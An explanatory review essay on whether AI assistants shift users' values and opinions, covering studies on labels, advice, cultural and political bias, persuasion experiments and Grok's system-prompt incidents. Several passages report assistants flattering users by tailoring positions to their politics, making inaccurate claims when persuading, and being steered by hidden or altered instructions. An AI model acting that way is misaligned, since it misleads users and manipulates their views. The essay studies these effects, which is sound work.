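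Labels that carry no hint of hostility appear to have less effect. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student-athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model wrote it, some that a human policy expert did, and the rest were told nothing about the author. Nearly 95% of the people who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how far attitudes moved. The message's persuasive effect therefore probably came mostly from its arguments.

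Labels can still change what people say about advice. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), readers rated the overall quality of the same AI-style advice about half a standard deviation higher when it had an expert label than when it had none. But such ratings are an unreliable guide to influence. In experiments on everyday use, people's ratings of a model did not predict how far their values shifted, and warnings did not protect people from a slanted autocomplete tool.

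### Advice from a machine and from a person

An experiment on donations tests values more directly, because participants had to weigh their own interests against those of strangers. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and had them decide how much they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody.

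People rated ChatGPT as far more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, by more than 0.9 standard deviations on each measure, but their decisions hardly reflected this. They donated an average of £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

The experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The results are compatible with anything from a fall of about £10 to a rise of about £1 after talking to ChatGPT, compared with getting no advice. Groups of about 150 were too small to detect a lean that changed two decisions in a hundred. The two kinds of advice also weren't identical. ChatGPT wrote about eight times as many words as the human advisers, and only 64% of the people with a human adviser believed they were talking to a human.

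ChatGPT and human advisers did give similar advice on how much to donate, with suggested amounts averaging £36.70 and £35.90 respectively. But when the researchers had ChatGPT make the decision on its own, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. Maier and colleagues conclude that it accommodated the users' perspective during the conversations. Anyone who took its suggestion as the general view of what to give would, to some extent, have been getting their own view back. This also complicates the prestige account, because people can't adopt a trusted adviser's position if the adviser has already dropped it to suit them.

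Earlier comparisons of human and AI advice have had mixed results. Maier and colleagues note that advice encouraging cheating made people more dishonest whether it came from a human or an AI, but that in some economic games people preferred human advice and behaved more generously after it.

Luettgau and colleagues had 1,147 people in the UK research political topics such as immigration and climate change, using either a chatbot or an internet search engine, which has no personality. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, and both moved slightly towards progressive views on the topics they had researched. The changes were almost the same size in each group. If people gave chatbots special authority, the chatbot would probably have moved them further than the search results did.

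### Which questions suit which bias

The expert account fits better than the majority account, but mostly for questions with checkable answers. If the woman asks about rents or taxes in the new city, she can check a few answers and reasonably rely on the rest. On policies that specialists have studied, such as rent control, an assistant can also gain credibility from the specialists, as long as users don't think it is working for the other side. "Most economists think" appeals to both expertise and a majority, and the experiment on economic views can't separate the effect of either appeal from the effect of the arguments themselves.

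Following a supposed majority makes more sense for questions of custom, such as how much to tip, where what other people do is itself a reason to do it. The woman may likewise want to know whether people her age normally move five hours away from a sick father, and she may feel freer to go if the assistant tells her that many do. This is a guess about how people would react, and it is worth testing.

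Both accounts are harder to apply to the question of how much a career should matter compared with a family. No score shows who is right, no profession has settled the question, and in the donation experiment even a highly trusted adviser had no measurable effect on a similar trade-off. If assistants do change how people weigh such trade-offs, it is probably less because people defer to them than because of which considerations they raise and how often.

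## Which values do assistants express, and who sets them?

ChatGPT could mention a job's salary before a user's sick father in a million conversations, even if nobody at OpenAI decided that it should. The order might come from the writing it was trained on, from people who rated its earlier answers, or from a rule its developers wrote for another purpose. Someone could also have chosen it deliberately. The difference matters because if somebody can choose a tendency, somebody can later change it, for better or worse.

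### How values get into a model

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. If most of the career advice there opens with pay and prospects, the model's advice will tend to open with them too. At this stage the model isn't yet an assistant. If someone asks it for the capital of France, it may well continue with a question about the capital of Germany, as Timoneda (2026) explains in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*.

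Post-training, the next stage, teaches the model to answer requests. Developers show it examples of requests paired with good responses, and a few thousand pairs can be enough. They then have people rank several of its answers to the same request, train a second model to predict the rankings, and adjust the first model towards answers that the second scores highly. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, people ranked between four and nine answers to each request. The model generalises from these rankings, so what raters like in one answer affects many others. If they prefer decisive advice, for example, the model may become more likely to tell someone considering a job offer to take it.

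Companies also write down how they want a model to behave, and raters apply these rules together with their own judgement. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. Finally, the developer can add a system prompt, which gives the model instructions before the user's first message, and filters that block or alter some answers. A company can rewrite a system prompt in minutes, while a new round of post-training takes time and money. Outsiders usually cannot tell which of these steps produced a particular answer.

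### Putting survey questions to a model

Researchers usually measure a model's values by giving it a questionnaire that people have already answered. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel built a world map of values from ten survey questions on subjects such as happiness, the importance of God, abortion and respect for authority. One axis runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and protecting the environment. The other runs from traditional to secular values.

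Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, put the ten questions to five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, and placed their answers on the map beside those of 107 countries and territories. All five models' answers resembled those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. When the researchers told GPT-4o to answer as someone from a given country, its average distance from that country's real answers fell from 2.42 units to 1.57. The distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36 for Jordan but rose from 0.20 to 2.43 for Finland.

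OpenAI has since replaced all of these models. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) repeated the test on twelve models from several countries, though most were small or old and only Claude Sonnet 4.6 was recent. Two models refused too many questions to be placed on the map. The other ten, including four from Chinese developers, all fell in its self-expression half. This is evidence against the simple idea that a model takes on the values of the country whose language makes up most of its training data, although the researchers asked every question in English.

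The general lean was more stable than any model's exact position. Making the instructions friendlier or more combative moved one model by 2.4 units, more than the distance between many countries. To estimate how much of this was noise, Nguyen and Ahmad added the spread in a model's answers across repeated runs to the spread across 30 wordings, then divided the sum by the spread between models. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 combinations of model and question, which means, roughly, that rewording the question can change the answer as much as switching models does. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer on whether homosexuality is justifiable in 25 of 29 rewordings of the standard question.

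A model's answer to a political question depends on everything in its input, including the question's tone and language, whereas a person usually has some view on an issue like abortion before being asked. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) counted 30 changes of stance across seven models when researchers asked political questions in a different language. One likely reason is that each language leads a model to draw on a different part of its training text. Turkish writing, for instance, may more often support Turkey's side in the dispute over the Aegean islands, and Greek writing the Greek side.

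Many of the prompts in both map studies told the model to answer as an average human being. A model that did this well would land near the world average, so landing near Finland partly shows that it is wrong about what people in general think. It doesn't mean the model would advise the woman with the job offer as a Finn would. Tao and colleagues caution that survey answers may not predict how a model behaves in ordinary conversations.

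### Do rival assistants agree?

Writing tasks are closer to ordinary use. *IssueBench* (2025) combined 212 issues with 3,916 kinds of request taken from real conversations, and found that eight models from four families had very similar biases on the great majority of issues.

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) adapted this method to the Swedish election of September 2026. The researchers asked six models in Swedish for essays, speeches, social media captions and other texts on 107 policy proposals, without saying which side to take. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then scored each text from −2 (entirely against the proposal) to +2 (entirely for it), though the researchers had not yet finished checking its scores against human judgements. A correlation of 1 between two models would mean their average scores rose and fell together perfectly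 across the 107 proposals.

| Model | Average correlation with the other five | Proposals on which most texts were balanced | Proposals on which most texts were entirely in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.82 | 31 | 21 |
| Gemini | 0.82 | 43 | 27 |
| DeepSeek | 0.81 | 11 | 38 |
| Mistral | 0.79 | 22 | 31 |
| ChatGPT | 0.77 | 77 | 2 |
| Grok | 0.63 | 9 | 50 |

The agreement among the first four models is striking because companies in the US, France and China made these models. ChatGPT differs mainly in giving both sides more often, while Grok favours different proposals, particularly on migration, crime and gender. Grok averaged +1.22 on whether health and education staff should have to report undocumented migrants, while the other five averaged −0.03.

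The scores don't translate directly into political views, however. The five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender, but also +0.79 on repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act, which points the opposite way. When asked for an essay about a proposal, models seem to write in its favour by default, whatever the proposal. No model wrote mostly opposing texts on any of the 107 proposals. When explicitly asked for a text against a proposal, all six models complied at least 97% of the time. Users who already have a view can therefore easily get a text that supports it, and the default mostly affects those who haven't made up their minds.

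All six models came closest to the Social Democrats, Sweden's largest party, but the differences in distance between parties were not statistically significant. *PoliticsBench* (2026), which tested eight models in longer role-plays, found a clearer liberal lean in most of them. On a scale from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal), seven scored between 19 and 39. Grok averaged −8, but its scores varied so much between scenarios that its average was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

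Assistants can also respond to the views people reveal in real conversations. Timoneda ran 7,500 conversations in which scripted users first made their politics clear through small talk, then asked a question such as whether abortion should be legal, and pressed twice for a direct answer. He counted a reply that only set out both sides as a refusal to take a position. On abortion, GPT-5.5 refused only 7% of the time, while the other five systems refused between 76% and 100%. On a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), GPT-5.5's answers averaged 8.4 for strongly liberal users and 4.8 for strongly conservative ones. DeepSeek rarely answered, but when it did, its averages ranged from 8.2 down to 0.1. Gemma, an open model from Google, never took a position. Claude took one in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users but in only 3% of its answers to everyone else.

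On climate change and Nazism, by contrast, five of the six systems kept the same position whoever was asking. All six moved towards the user's taste on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so they can all adapt their answers to the user, but they do so much less on some subjects than on others.

In the pull model, an assistant takes the same position with everyone on a settled question, but on a contested one it may vary its position with the user or take none. It is therefore easier to imagine users shifting in the same direction on climate policy than on abortion. The woman's question may be closer to the one about pizza, since a developer has little reason to fear accusations of bias towards careers. If so, the assistant would lean towards whatever she already seemed to want.

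### The same ideas in different models

Different models might also come up with similar ideas. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests, such as for a metaphor about time or a motto for a self-help page. The researchers converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then scored how similar the lists were, with 1 being a perfect match. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba produced exactly the same motto. In a plot of time metaphors from 25 models, the paper describes two main groups, a larger one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver.

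Some similarity is expected, because any two answers to the same request have a lot in common. Two descriptions of a phone case, for example, will both mention phones. For reference, Jiang and colleagues reported that unrelated answers score between 0.1 and 0.2, but noted that this isn't a matched baseline. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) tried a stricter comparison, using pairs of answers to the same request that expressed really different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs still scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so some of the similarity remains unexplained.

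Schaeffer and colleagues also found that the two groups of metaphors were misleading. In 750 answers from 15 newer models, about 80% compared time to a river and 14% to a weaver, and there were many rarer images. In a set of answers from the original study, 90% used the river and only 3% used weaving. One dominant metaphor is hardly more reassuring than two for anyone worried about uniformity. But time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and changing the prompt reliably produced more variety.

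Neither paper collected human answers to the same requests, and perhaps most people would also say that time is a river. Without human answers, it is also hard to interpret similar advice from assistants. Even if five assistants all tell the woman to think about her salary, her prospects and her father, five sensible friends might well do the same. The friends would probably differ more over which of these should matter most, and similarity scores for whole answers measure that poorly.

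### Would they pull users towards the middle?

In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (Financial Times, 28 March 2026), the columnist John Burn-Murdoch concluded that all the assistants he tested nudge people away from extreme positions and towards those of experts. Grok guided conversations towards the centre-right, and GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek towards the centre-left. According to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026), the analysis drew on the Cooperative Election Study, a large US survey.

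In UnHerd (2026), the organisational scientist James Rosen-Birch explained that Burn-Murdoch used language models in place of human users, gave half of them views drawn from the survey, and had them discuss politics with each assistant. Burn-Murdoch then calculated each simulated user's final position as 80% of its starting position plus 20% of the assistant's.

This is the pull model with m = 0.2. Suppose −10 is the far left, 10 is the far right, and an assistant answers everyone at −1. A user at −9 ends at 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × (−1) = −7.4, and a user at 9 ends at 7. Both become more moderate, but the formula guarantees this for anyone who starts out more extreme than the assistant's answer. The analysis is therefore some evidence of where the assistants stand, which bears on the third link of the argument, but not of whether users move, which is the fourth link.

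Rosen-Birch objected that the 20% had no good basis. Burn-Murdoch had cited a study of conversations in which models were trying to persuade people, which assistants don't normally do. Rosen-Birch also accused him of completely ignoring sycophancy. That seems unfair, since Burn-Murdoch reported that the moderating effect remained, on average, when the assistants knew the user's politics. But Timoneda's results suggest there may be exceptions. The few answers DeepSeek gave to strongly conservative users on abortion were about as far from the centre as the scale allowed.

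The moderate positions are plausible and fit the Swedish results reasonably well, but that doesn't show whether a pull towards expert opinion would be good.

### What happens when models rewrite each other's text

Text increasingly passes through several models before it reaches a user. One model might draft an article about moving for work, a second summarise it, and a third use the summary to answer someone's question. Each model can slightly change which values the text favours.

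Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, tested this with chains of 50 steps. They gave a model a human-written text and asked it to rephrase, continue or take inspiration from it. A fresh copy of the model then did the same with the result, and so on. They used six models and 20 starting texts, and measured how toxic, positive, difficult and long the text was at each step.

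The texts often continued to change substantially after the first rewrite. Toxicity quickly fell to almost nothing, whatever its starting level. GPT-3.5 tended to shorten texts, while Mixtral tended to lengthen them. These tendencies were strongest when the model had the most freedom, as when it continued a text, and weakest when it only had to rephrase one.

Repeated rewriting by a model follows the same arithmetic as a person repeatedly consulting one source. If each rewriting moves a text 5% of the remaining distance towards the level of optimism the model tends to produce, one rewriting makes little difference, but 50 cover 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, of the original distance. The drift slows as the text approaches that level, so its optimism levels off, and the end result depends less on the original author and more on the model.

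Testing single answers can mislead. In one task, Mistral-7B's texts were less toxic than Llama3-8B's after the first step but much more toxic after the ninth. A slant too small to notice in one summary could matter over a chain of summaries.

The evidence about values is indirect because Perez and colleagues did not measure them, and the models they tested are now old. Few texts pass through 50 models without a person editing them. A chain that mixes models with opposite leanings could also cancel some of the drift, but this effect might be limited because rival models seem to share many of their political leanings.

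### What the companies' rules say

OpenAI's Model Spec makes objectivity a default. When announcing an earlier version, OpenAI said the aim was to help users make their own best decisions without steering them with an agenda. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that users, and other companies that build on its models, can override this default only with explicit instructions. OpenAI also promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. That promise doesn't apply to other companies' products, so another company could build a slanted assistant on the same model.

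Anthropic's constitution plays a crucial role in training Claude and shapes its behaviour, according to *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). The document asks Claude to be even-handed on contested political questions and, by default, not to volunteer its own opinions on them. Fortune (2025) reported in November that Anthropic was trying to train Claude to treat competing viewpoints with equal depth.

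These rules visibly affect what assistants say, but don't control it precisely. In the Swedish study, ChatGPT mostly wrote balanced texts on 77 of the 107 proposals, much as a rule of objectivity would suggest. But when Timoneda's users pressed GPT-5.5 on abortion, it nearly always took a position, and the position depended on who was asking. Claude was as reticent as its constitution would suggest, except with strongly conservative users. Probably no one at either company intended these differences between users.

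OpenAI gives several reasons why its models don't fully follow the Model Spec. Training can lag behind changes to the rules, accidentally teach the wrong thing, and can't cover every situation. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently elsewhere. OpenAI's and Anthropic's own tests for political bias may miss some of this. Timoneda points out that OpenAI grades answers to about 500 questions, each in five versions with different slants, and that Anthropic asks Claude for opposing positions in paired requests. Both tests vary the question but not what the model has learned about the user over several messages.

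### Governments and owners

China sets the strictest formal requirements. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require public services to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content such as calls to overthrow the socialist system. A 2024 technical standard for applying these rules requires developers to maintain one set of questions that a model should refuse and another that it shouldn't. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The second set includes questions about China's political system and history, so a model can't pass by refusing every sensitive question.

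A state can therefore specify quite precisely how a model handles a list of subjects. It seems harder to give the model a distinctive outlook on everything else. DeepSeek comes from China, but its profile on Swedish policy resembled those of Claude and Gemini, although it more often wrote texts entirely in favour of a proposal. The researchers accessed it through an intermediary service, which may not apply the same filters as DeepSeek's own app. A slightly favourable account of Chinese history would be much harder for outsiders to notice than a refusal about Chinese politics, which they can spot in a single conversation.

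The US government has used its purchasing power to influence the values that AI models express. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which tells agencies to buy only language models that seek the truth and are ideologically neutral. It lists diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma it is meant to keep out. The order covers only federal purchases, but it could also affect the models companies sell to the public, because a company may prefer not to maintain two versions. Fortune described Anthropic's work on even-handedness in the context of the government's campaign against "woke" AI, but that doesn't show that the campaign prompted the work.

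The order doesn't define neutrality in a way that developers could easily measure. ChatGPT's Swedish essays were neutral if that means giving both sides, but neutrality could also mean siding with the evidence, even if one party dislikes the result. The order allows suppliers to show that they are open about ideological judgements by disclosing system prompts, specifications or test results. That could help outsiders notice a deliberate slant, at least if the companies also make that information public.

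The clearest cases of an owner's instructions going wrong come from Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI. On 14 May 2025, Grok's account on X began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about unrelated topics. Users noticed within hours. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the system prompt so that Grok would give a particular response on a political topic. The company then started publishing Grok's system prompts.

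In early July, that public record showed a new instruction for Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days, Grok was praising Hitler on X and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the line and later blamed a wider update that was live for about 16 hours and had restored old instructions to be blunt and to match the tone of other users' posts. Whichever instruction was most responsible, a few sentences changed Grok's behavior far more than their author could have wanted.

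Outsiders caught both changes quickly because the results were absurd and appeared in public. A later change was much harder to notice. Timoneda compared Grok 3 with Grok 4.3 and found that the newer version had stopped accommodating liberal users on abortion but still accommodated conservative ones. He notes that an average bias score would not have shown this. The Swedish results also suggest that Grok now leans further right than its rivals on migration, crime and gender, but its scores still rise and fall with theirs across most issues. An owner can apparently shift a model's positions a fair amount on chosen subjects without giving it an entirely different set of values.

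Most people use assistants in private, where nobody else sees a strange reply. Researchers, journalists and rival parties look for political slants, but hardly anyone checks how much weight an assistant gives to careers compared with families, and there is no agreed balance to check it against. If routine retraining led an assistant to list points about careers earlier for every user, the tests above would probably not catch it.

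## How far can an assistant move opinions when told to persuade?

An assistant that favours certain values in its answers spreads them only if users' views move towards those values. In the largest experiments on this, researchers choose a position, tell a model to argue for it, and measure how far people's views have moved by the end of the conversation. A model giving ordinary advice, without instructions to persuade, would probably move people less, so the results give a rough upper limit on the effect of a single conversation, but not of years of conversations.

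### What makes a model persuasive

The biggest set of experiments comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, December 2025). The researchers collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 UK adults, some of whom took part more than once. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. The statements covered 707 issues in areas such as healthcare, immigration and tax. Most participants then discussed the statement with one of 19 models instructed to argue for a particular side, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved people about 9.4 points relative to the control group, or 15.2 points if they had disagreed at the start.

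Hackenburg and colleagues then separated the things that might make a model more persuasive:

| What changed | Gain in points | Effect without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power used to train the model | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of its August 2024 version | 3.5 | 8.6 |
| Extra training for persuasion, open models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Extra training for persuasion, commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
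| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Information about the user | 0.4 | 8.5 |

Larger models were more persuasive when the researchers gave them all the same post-training. Among commercial models, whose post-training differs, size made no reliable difference. The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, yet they differed in persuasiveness by more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. OpenAI may not have been trying to make the newer version more persuasive. A routine update could change how strongly an assistant influences people without the company noticing.

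For the extra persuasion training, the researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the user's opinion. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the largest predicted shift. Developers use raters' preferences in much the same way, but to select for approval. In the 2025 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, this method increased the opinion shift produced by a small open model from about 6 points to 9, level with the older GPT-4o. Training models to imitate 9,000 successful conversations had no detectable effect on persuasion.

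Information about the user, such as age, politics and reasons for the original view, never added more than one point. This lessens the concern about manipulation through personal data, but it also means that a source can persuade a large and varied population while knowing little about its members. The models of one-to-many transmission make a similar assumption, that a single source reaches everyone and influences everyone equally.

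The researchers also assigned each conversation one of eight strategies. Telling the model to use facts and evidence worked best. It worked better than telling the model to show that other people agreed, which is slight evidence against the idea that people follow an assistant because they think it reflects the majority view. Moral reframing, which fits the argument to the user's own moral values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the user's views before arguing, both did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Human persuaders might still do better with both.

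Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation between conditions. The researchers randomised the instructions, not the number of claims, so something else about fact-filled replies, such as an air of competence, might explain part of the effect. But the simplest explanation is that people learned, or thought they learned, relevant information, which could change their attitudes without changing their values.

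### The cost in accuracy

Many of those factual claims were wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues extracted 466,769 claims from the conversations and had a model with web search rate the accuracy of each from 0 to 100. On a sample, its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of claims scored above 50, but that share was lower in most of the conditions that made models more persuasive. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, it made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than ten, and the share scoring above 50 dropped from 78% to 62%. GPT-4.5's share dropped from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

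The falsehoods don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use made-up information, it persuaded people no better than it did without that instruction. That test was weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all the conditions, for a given total number of claims, having more false ones wasn't associated with more persuasion either. Perhaps models make false claims because they run out of accurate ones when they have to produce a new fact every few seconds.

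To estimate how much someone intent on persuading people could shift their opinions, the researchers used a statistical model to predict which 500 conversations would be most persuasive, given the chatbot, the training and the instructions. Those conversations moved people 15.9 points on average, and moved those who had disagreed at the start 26.1 points. They averaged 22.5 claims, of which 30% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% in the average conversation.

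The trade-off isn't inevitable, since the training that imitated successful conversations made models about five percentage points more accurate and left their persuasiveness unchanged. All of these models date from May 2025 or earlier, and current ones might give answers that are both dense with information and accurate.

AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) quotes a warning that arguments made entirely of accurate claims can still mislead by omission. For values, omission is probably a bigger problem than inaccuracy. A chatbot could describe the new job truthfully for nine minutes without mentioning the woman's father, and a fact-checker would find no errors.

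### Candidates and ballot questions

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested whether chatbots could persuade voters in real elections. In late 2024, a chatbot argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in conversations with 2,306 Americans. The researchers ran similar experiments with 1,530 people in Canada and 2,118 in Poland before those countries' 2025 elections. Participants placed themselves between the two main candidates on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation.

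After people talked with opposing chatbots, the two groups differed by 2.9 points in the US, 10.0 in Canada and 9.9 in Poland, adjusting for their starting views. The gaps of about 10 points in Canada and Poland combine two movements in opposite directions, with each chatbot moving people by about five points. A larger American figure, of about 4 points, measures the shift among likely Trump voters alone. Polskie Radio reports that they moved 3.9 points towards Harris after talking with the chatbot that supported her, while likely Harris voters moved 2.3 points towards Trump.

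The American effect may have been smaller because nearly everyone had already made up their mind about Trump. The largest effect was on views of a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, which most people had presumably thought about much less. Among the 193 participants without an extreme view, those who heard the case for it ended up 22.7 points more favourable than those who heard the case against. If this pattern is general, assistants should have the most influence over choices that are new to the user. The woman may never have had to decide how much a promotion is worth, so an assistant might sway her more on that than on her role as a daughter, which she has had all her life.

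Here too, the chatbots were less persuasive without facts. When Lin and colleagues told them to avoid facts and evidence, the gap between the groups shrank from 10.0 to 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. In Poland, the chatbot supporting the conservative candidate, Karol Nawrocki, pushed his own supporters 3.3 points away from him when it argued without facts. Removing personalisation made no significant difference. Vargiu and Nai (2025) point out in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, their commentary on both studies, that chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, although the researchers had told the chatbots to stay truthful.

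The Massachusetts experiment comes closest to testing whether persuasion also shifts opinions on questions that weren't discussed, as a change in values should. Participants answered questions about related policies as well as the ballot measure. Among people without extreme views, the gap between the two groups was 16.1 points on legalising psychedelics in general, 8.9 on legalising drugs, 5.3 on synthetic drugs and 2.6 on cannabis, though the cannabis gap was not statistically significant. There was no gap on whether states or the federal government should decide.

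The effect spread to closely related opinions and was weaker on less related ones. If the chatbot had changed how much people valued personal freedom compared with public safety, their views on cannabis should have moved too, unless those were already too settled. Learning facts about the medical uses of psychedelics, by contrast, would produce roughly the pattern that Lin and colleagues found. The US election experiment looks similar, in that the chatbots shifted preferences between Harris and Trump but had no detectable effect on how warmly people felt towards Democrats or Republicans.

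### A month later

In one of the British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people for their opinions again after a month. Between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained, or 3 to 4 points of an initial effect of about 9.

Lin and colleagues contacted their American participants again more than a month later. About a third of the shift in preference during the conversation remained. That estimate would fall to a quarter if the 16% who didn't return had fully reverted to their original views.

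This method follows everyone whose opinion changed, so it counts someone who changed their mind because the survey made them think about the election the same as someone the chatbot convinced. Directly comparing the two groups after a month avoids that problem. The gap was then about a quarter of its original size, or less than one point, and was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Lin and colleagues reply that a direct comparison easily misses small effects. In their simulations, it detected real persistence only 41% of the time, compared with 85% for their own method. People who had talked with the chatbot for Harris were still 3 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for her, but no such effect remained for the chatbot for Trump. Some persistence in the US is plausible, but the evidence for persistence is much stronger in Britain.

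In the pull model, if the chatbot's position counts as 100 and a person starts at 50, a shift of 9 points covers 18% of the distance (m = 0.18), and about 7% of the distance is still covered after a month. If every conversation had the same effect, opinions would soon be close to the chatbot's. But people learn a given fact only once, so later conversations would probably move them less unless the model kept finding new arguments. None of these experiments had people hear the same side week after week, so they can't provide an estimate of m for long-term use.

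### Moral judgements

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on moral judgments, which are closer to values than political opinions are. At the University of Hong Kong, 53 people with an average age of 23 read about eight situations, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, or a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler. They rated how immoral each one was, from 1 to 9, then discussed four of them with a chatbot for five minutes each. The chatbot had hidden instructions to make the person more lenient if their first rating was above 5, and stricter if it was below 5. For the other four situations, participants chatted about something harmless, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. They rated each situation again straight after the chat and once more about two weeks later.

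The paper's standardised effect sizes are inconsistent (the abstract gives 2.069 for a result that appears as 2.269 in the main text), so the raw averages are a better guide:

| Situations | First rating | After the chat | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
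| Harmless chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

People appear to have moved 1.25 points towards strictness and 0.5 points towards leniency, and slightly further by the follow-up. Teng and colleagues conclude that the effects last and may grow.

Part of this could be regression to the mean. A single rating reflects a person's settled view plus some chance, such as their mood or how they happened to read the sentence. When someone gives a 2 or an 8, chance has often pushed the rating outwards, so their next rating will tend to be closer to the middle even if nothing has happened in between. Teng and colleagues sorted the situations that people discussed with the persuasive chatbot by whether the first rating was high or low, and the chatbot always pushed towards the middle, as chance would. The main comparison doesn't sort the other situations, so they would look stable even if chance were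 moving individual ratings, because the falls in high ratings and rises in low ones would largely cancel out.

A rough calculation shows how much regression to the mean could matter. Suppose that ratings average 5.6 and that two ratings of the same situation, two weeks apart, have a correlation of 0.7. The correlation is invented, but it isn't unusually low for a single question. Without any persuasion, situations that started at 7.48 would then average 5.6 + 0.7 × (7.48 − 5.6), or about 6.92, at the follow-up, which is most of the observed fall to 6.81. Situations that started at 3.19 would rise to about 3.91, roughly half of the observed rise.

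Teng and colleagues were aware of the problem and also sorted the control situations in their supplement. Immediately after the chat, ratings had changed only for situations that people had discussed with the persuasive chatbot, so there was probably some real persuasion. But after talking about cats and dogs for five minutes, people could repeat the rating they remembered giving, while those who had just discussed the situation had a reason to reconsider it. A neutral conversation about the same situation would have been a better control.

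The follow-up is less convincing. Over the two weeks, ratings fell significantly for control situations that had started high, as regression to the mean predicts, while ratings for the situations the chatbot had argued about didn't change. The supplement treats this as a sign that persuasion lasted. But if only the control ratings fell, the difference between the two groups shrank. To show how much of it remained, the paper would need to compare the change from the first rating to the last in both sorted groups, which it doesn't report. The lasting shift towards leniency could therefore be mostly regression. The shift towards strictness is too large to dismiss so easily, but it comes from only 26 people.

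DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment on economic views may have a milder form of the same problem. They found a shift equivalent to 30 points out of 100, more than the strongest combination in the British experiments achieved. But they included only people who already agreed with the view that ChatGPT argued against, and some of those people would probably have rated it a little lower the second time anyway.

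The Hong Kong result also doesn't establish a change in moral values. Participants judged the same situation each time, and nobody tested whether those who became stricter about one manager also became stricter about nepotism elsewhere. Their views on how much punishment the wrongdoer deserved changed little and inconsistently. Participants may also have noticed the persuasion. Teng and colleagues infer that they didn't, because participants found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing, but people can like a chatbot and find it convincing while knowing that it is arguing for something.

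### Human persuaders and campaign messages

In the US experiment, people who had talked with the chatbot arguing for Harris were 3.1 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for her than those who had talked with the one arguing for Trump. David Rand, one of the researchers behind both large studies, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than one would expect from campaign adverts. Vargiu and Nai put the realistic effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point.

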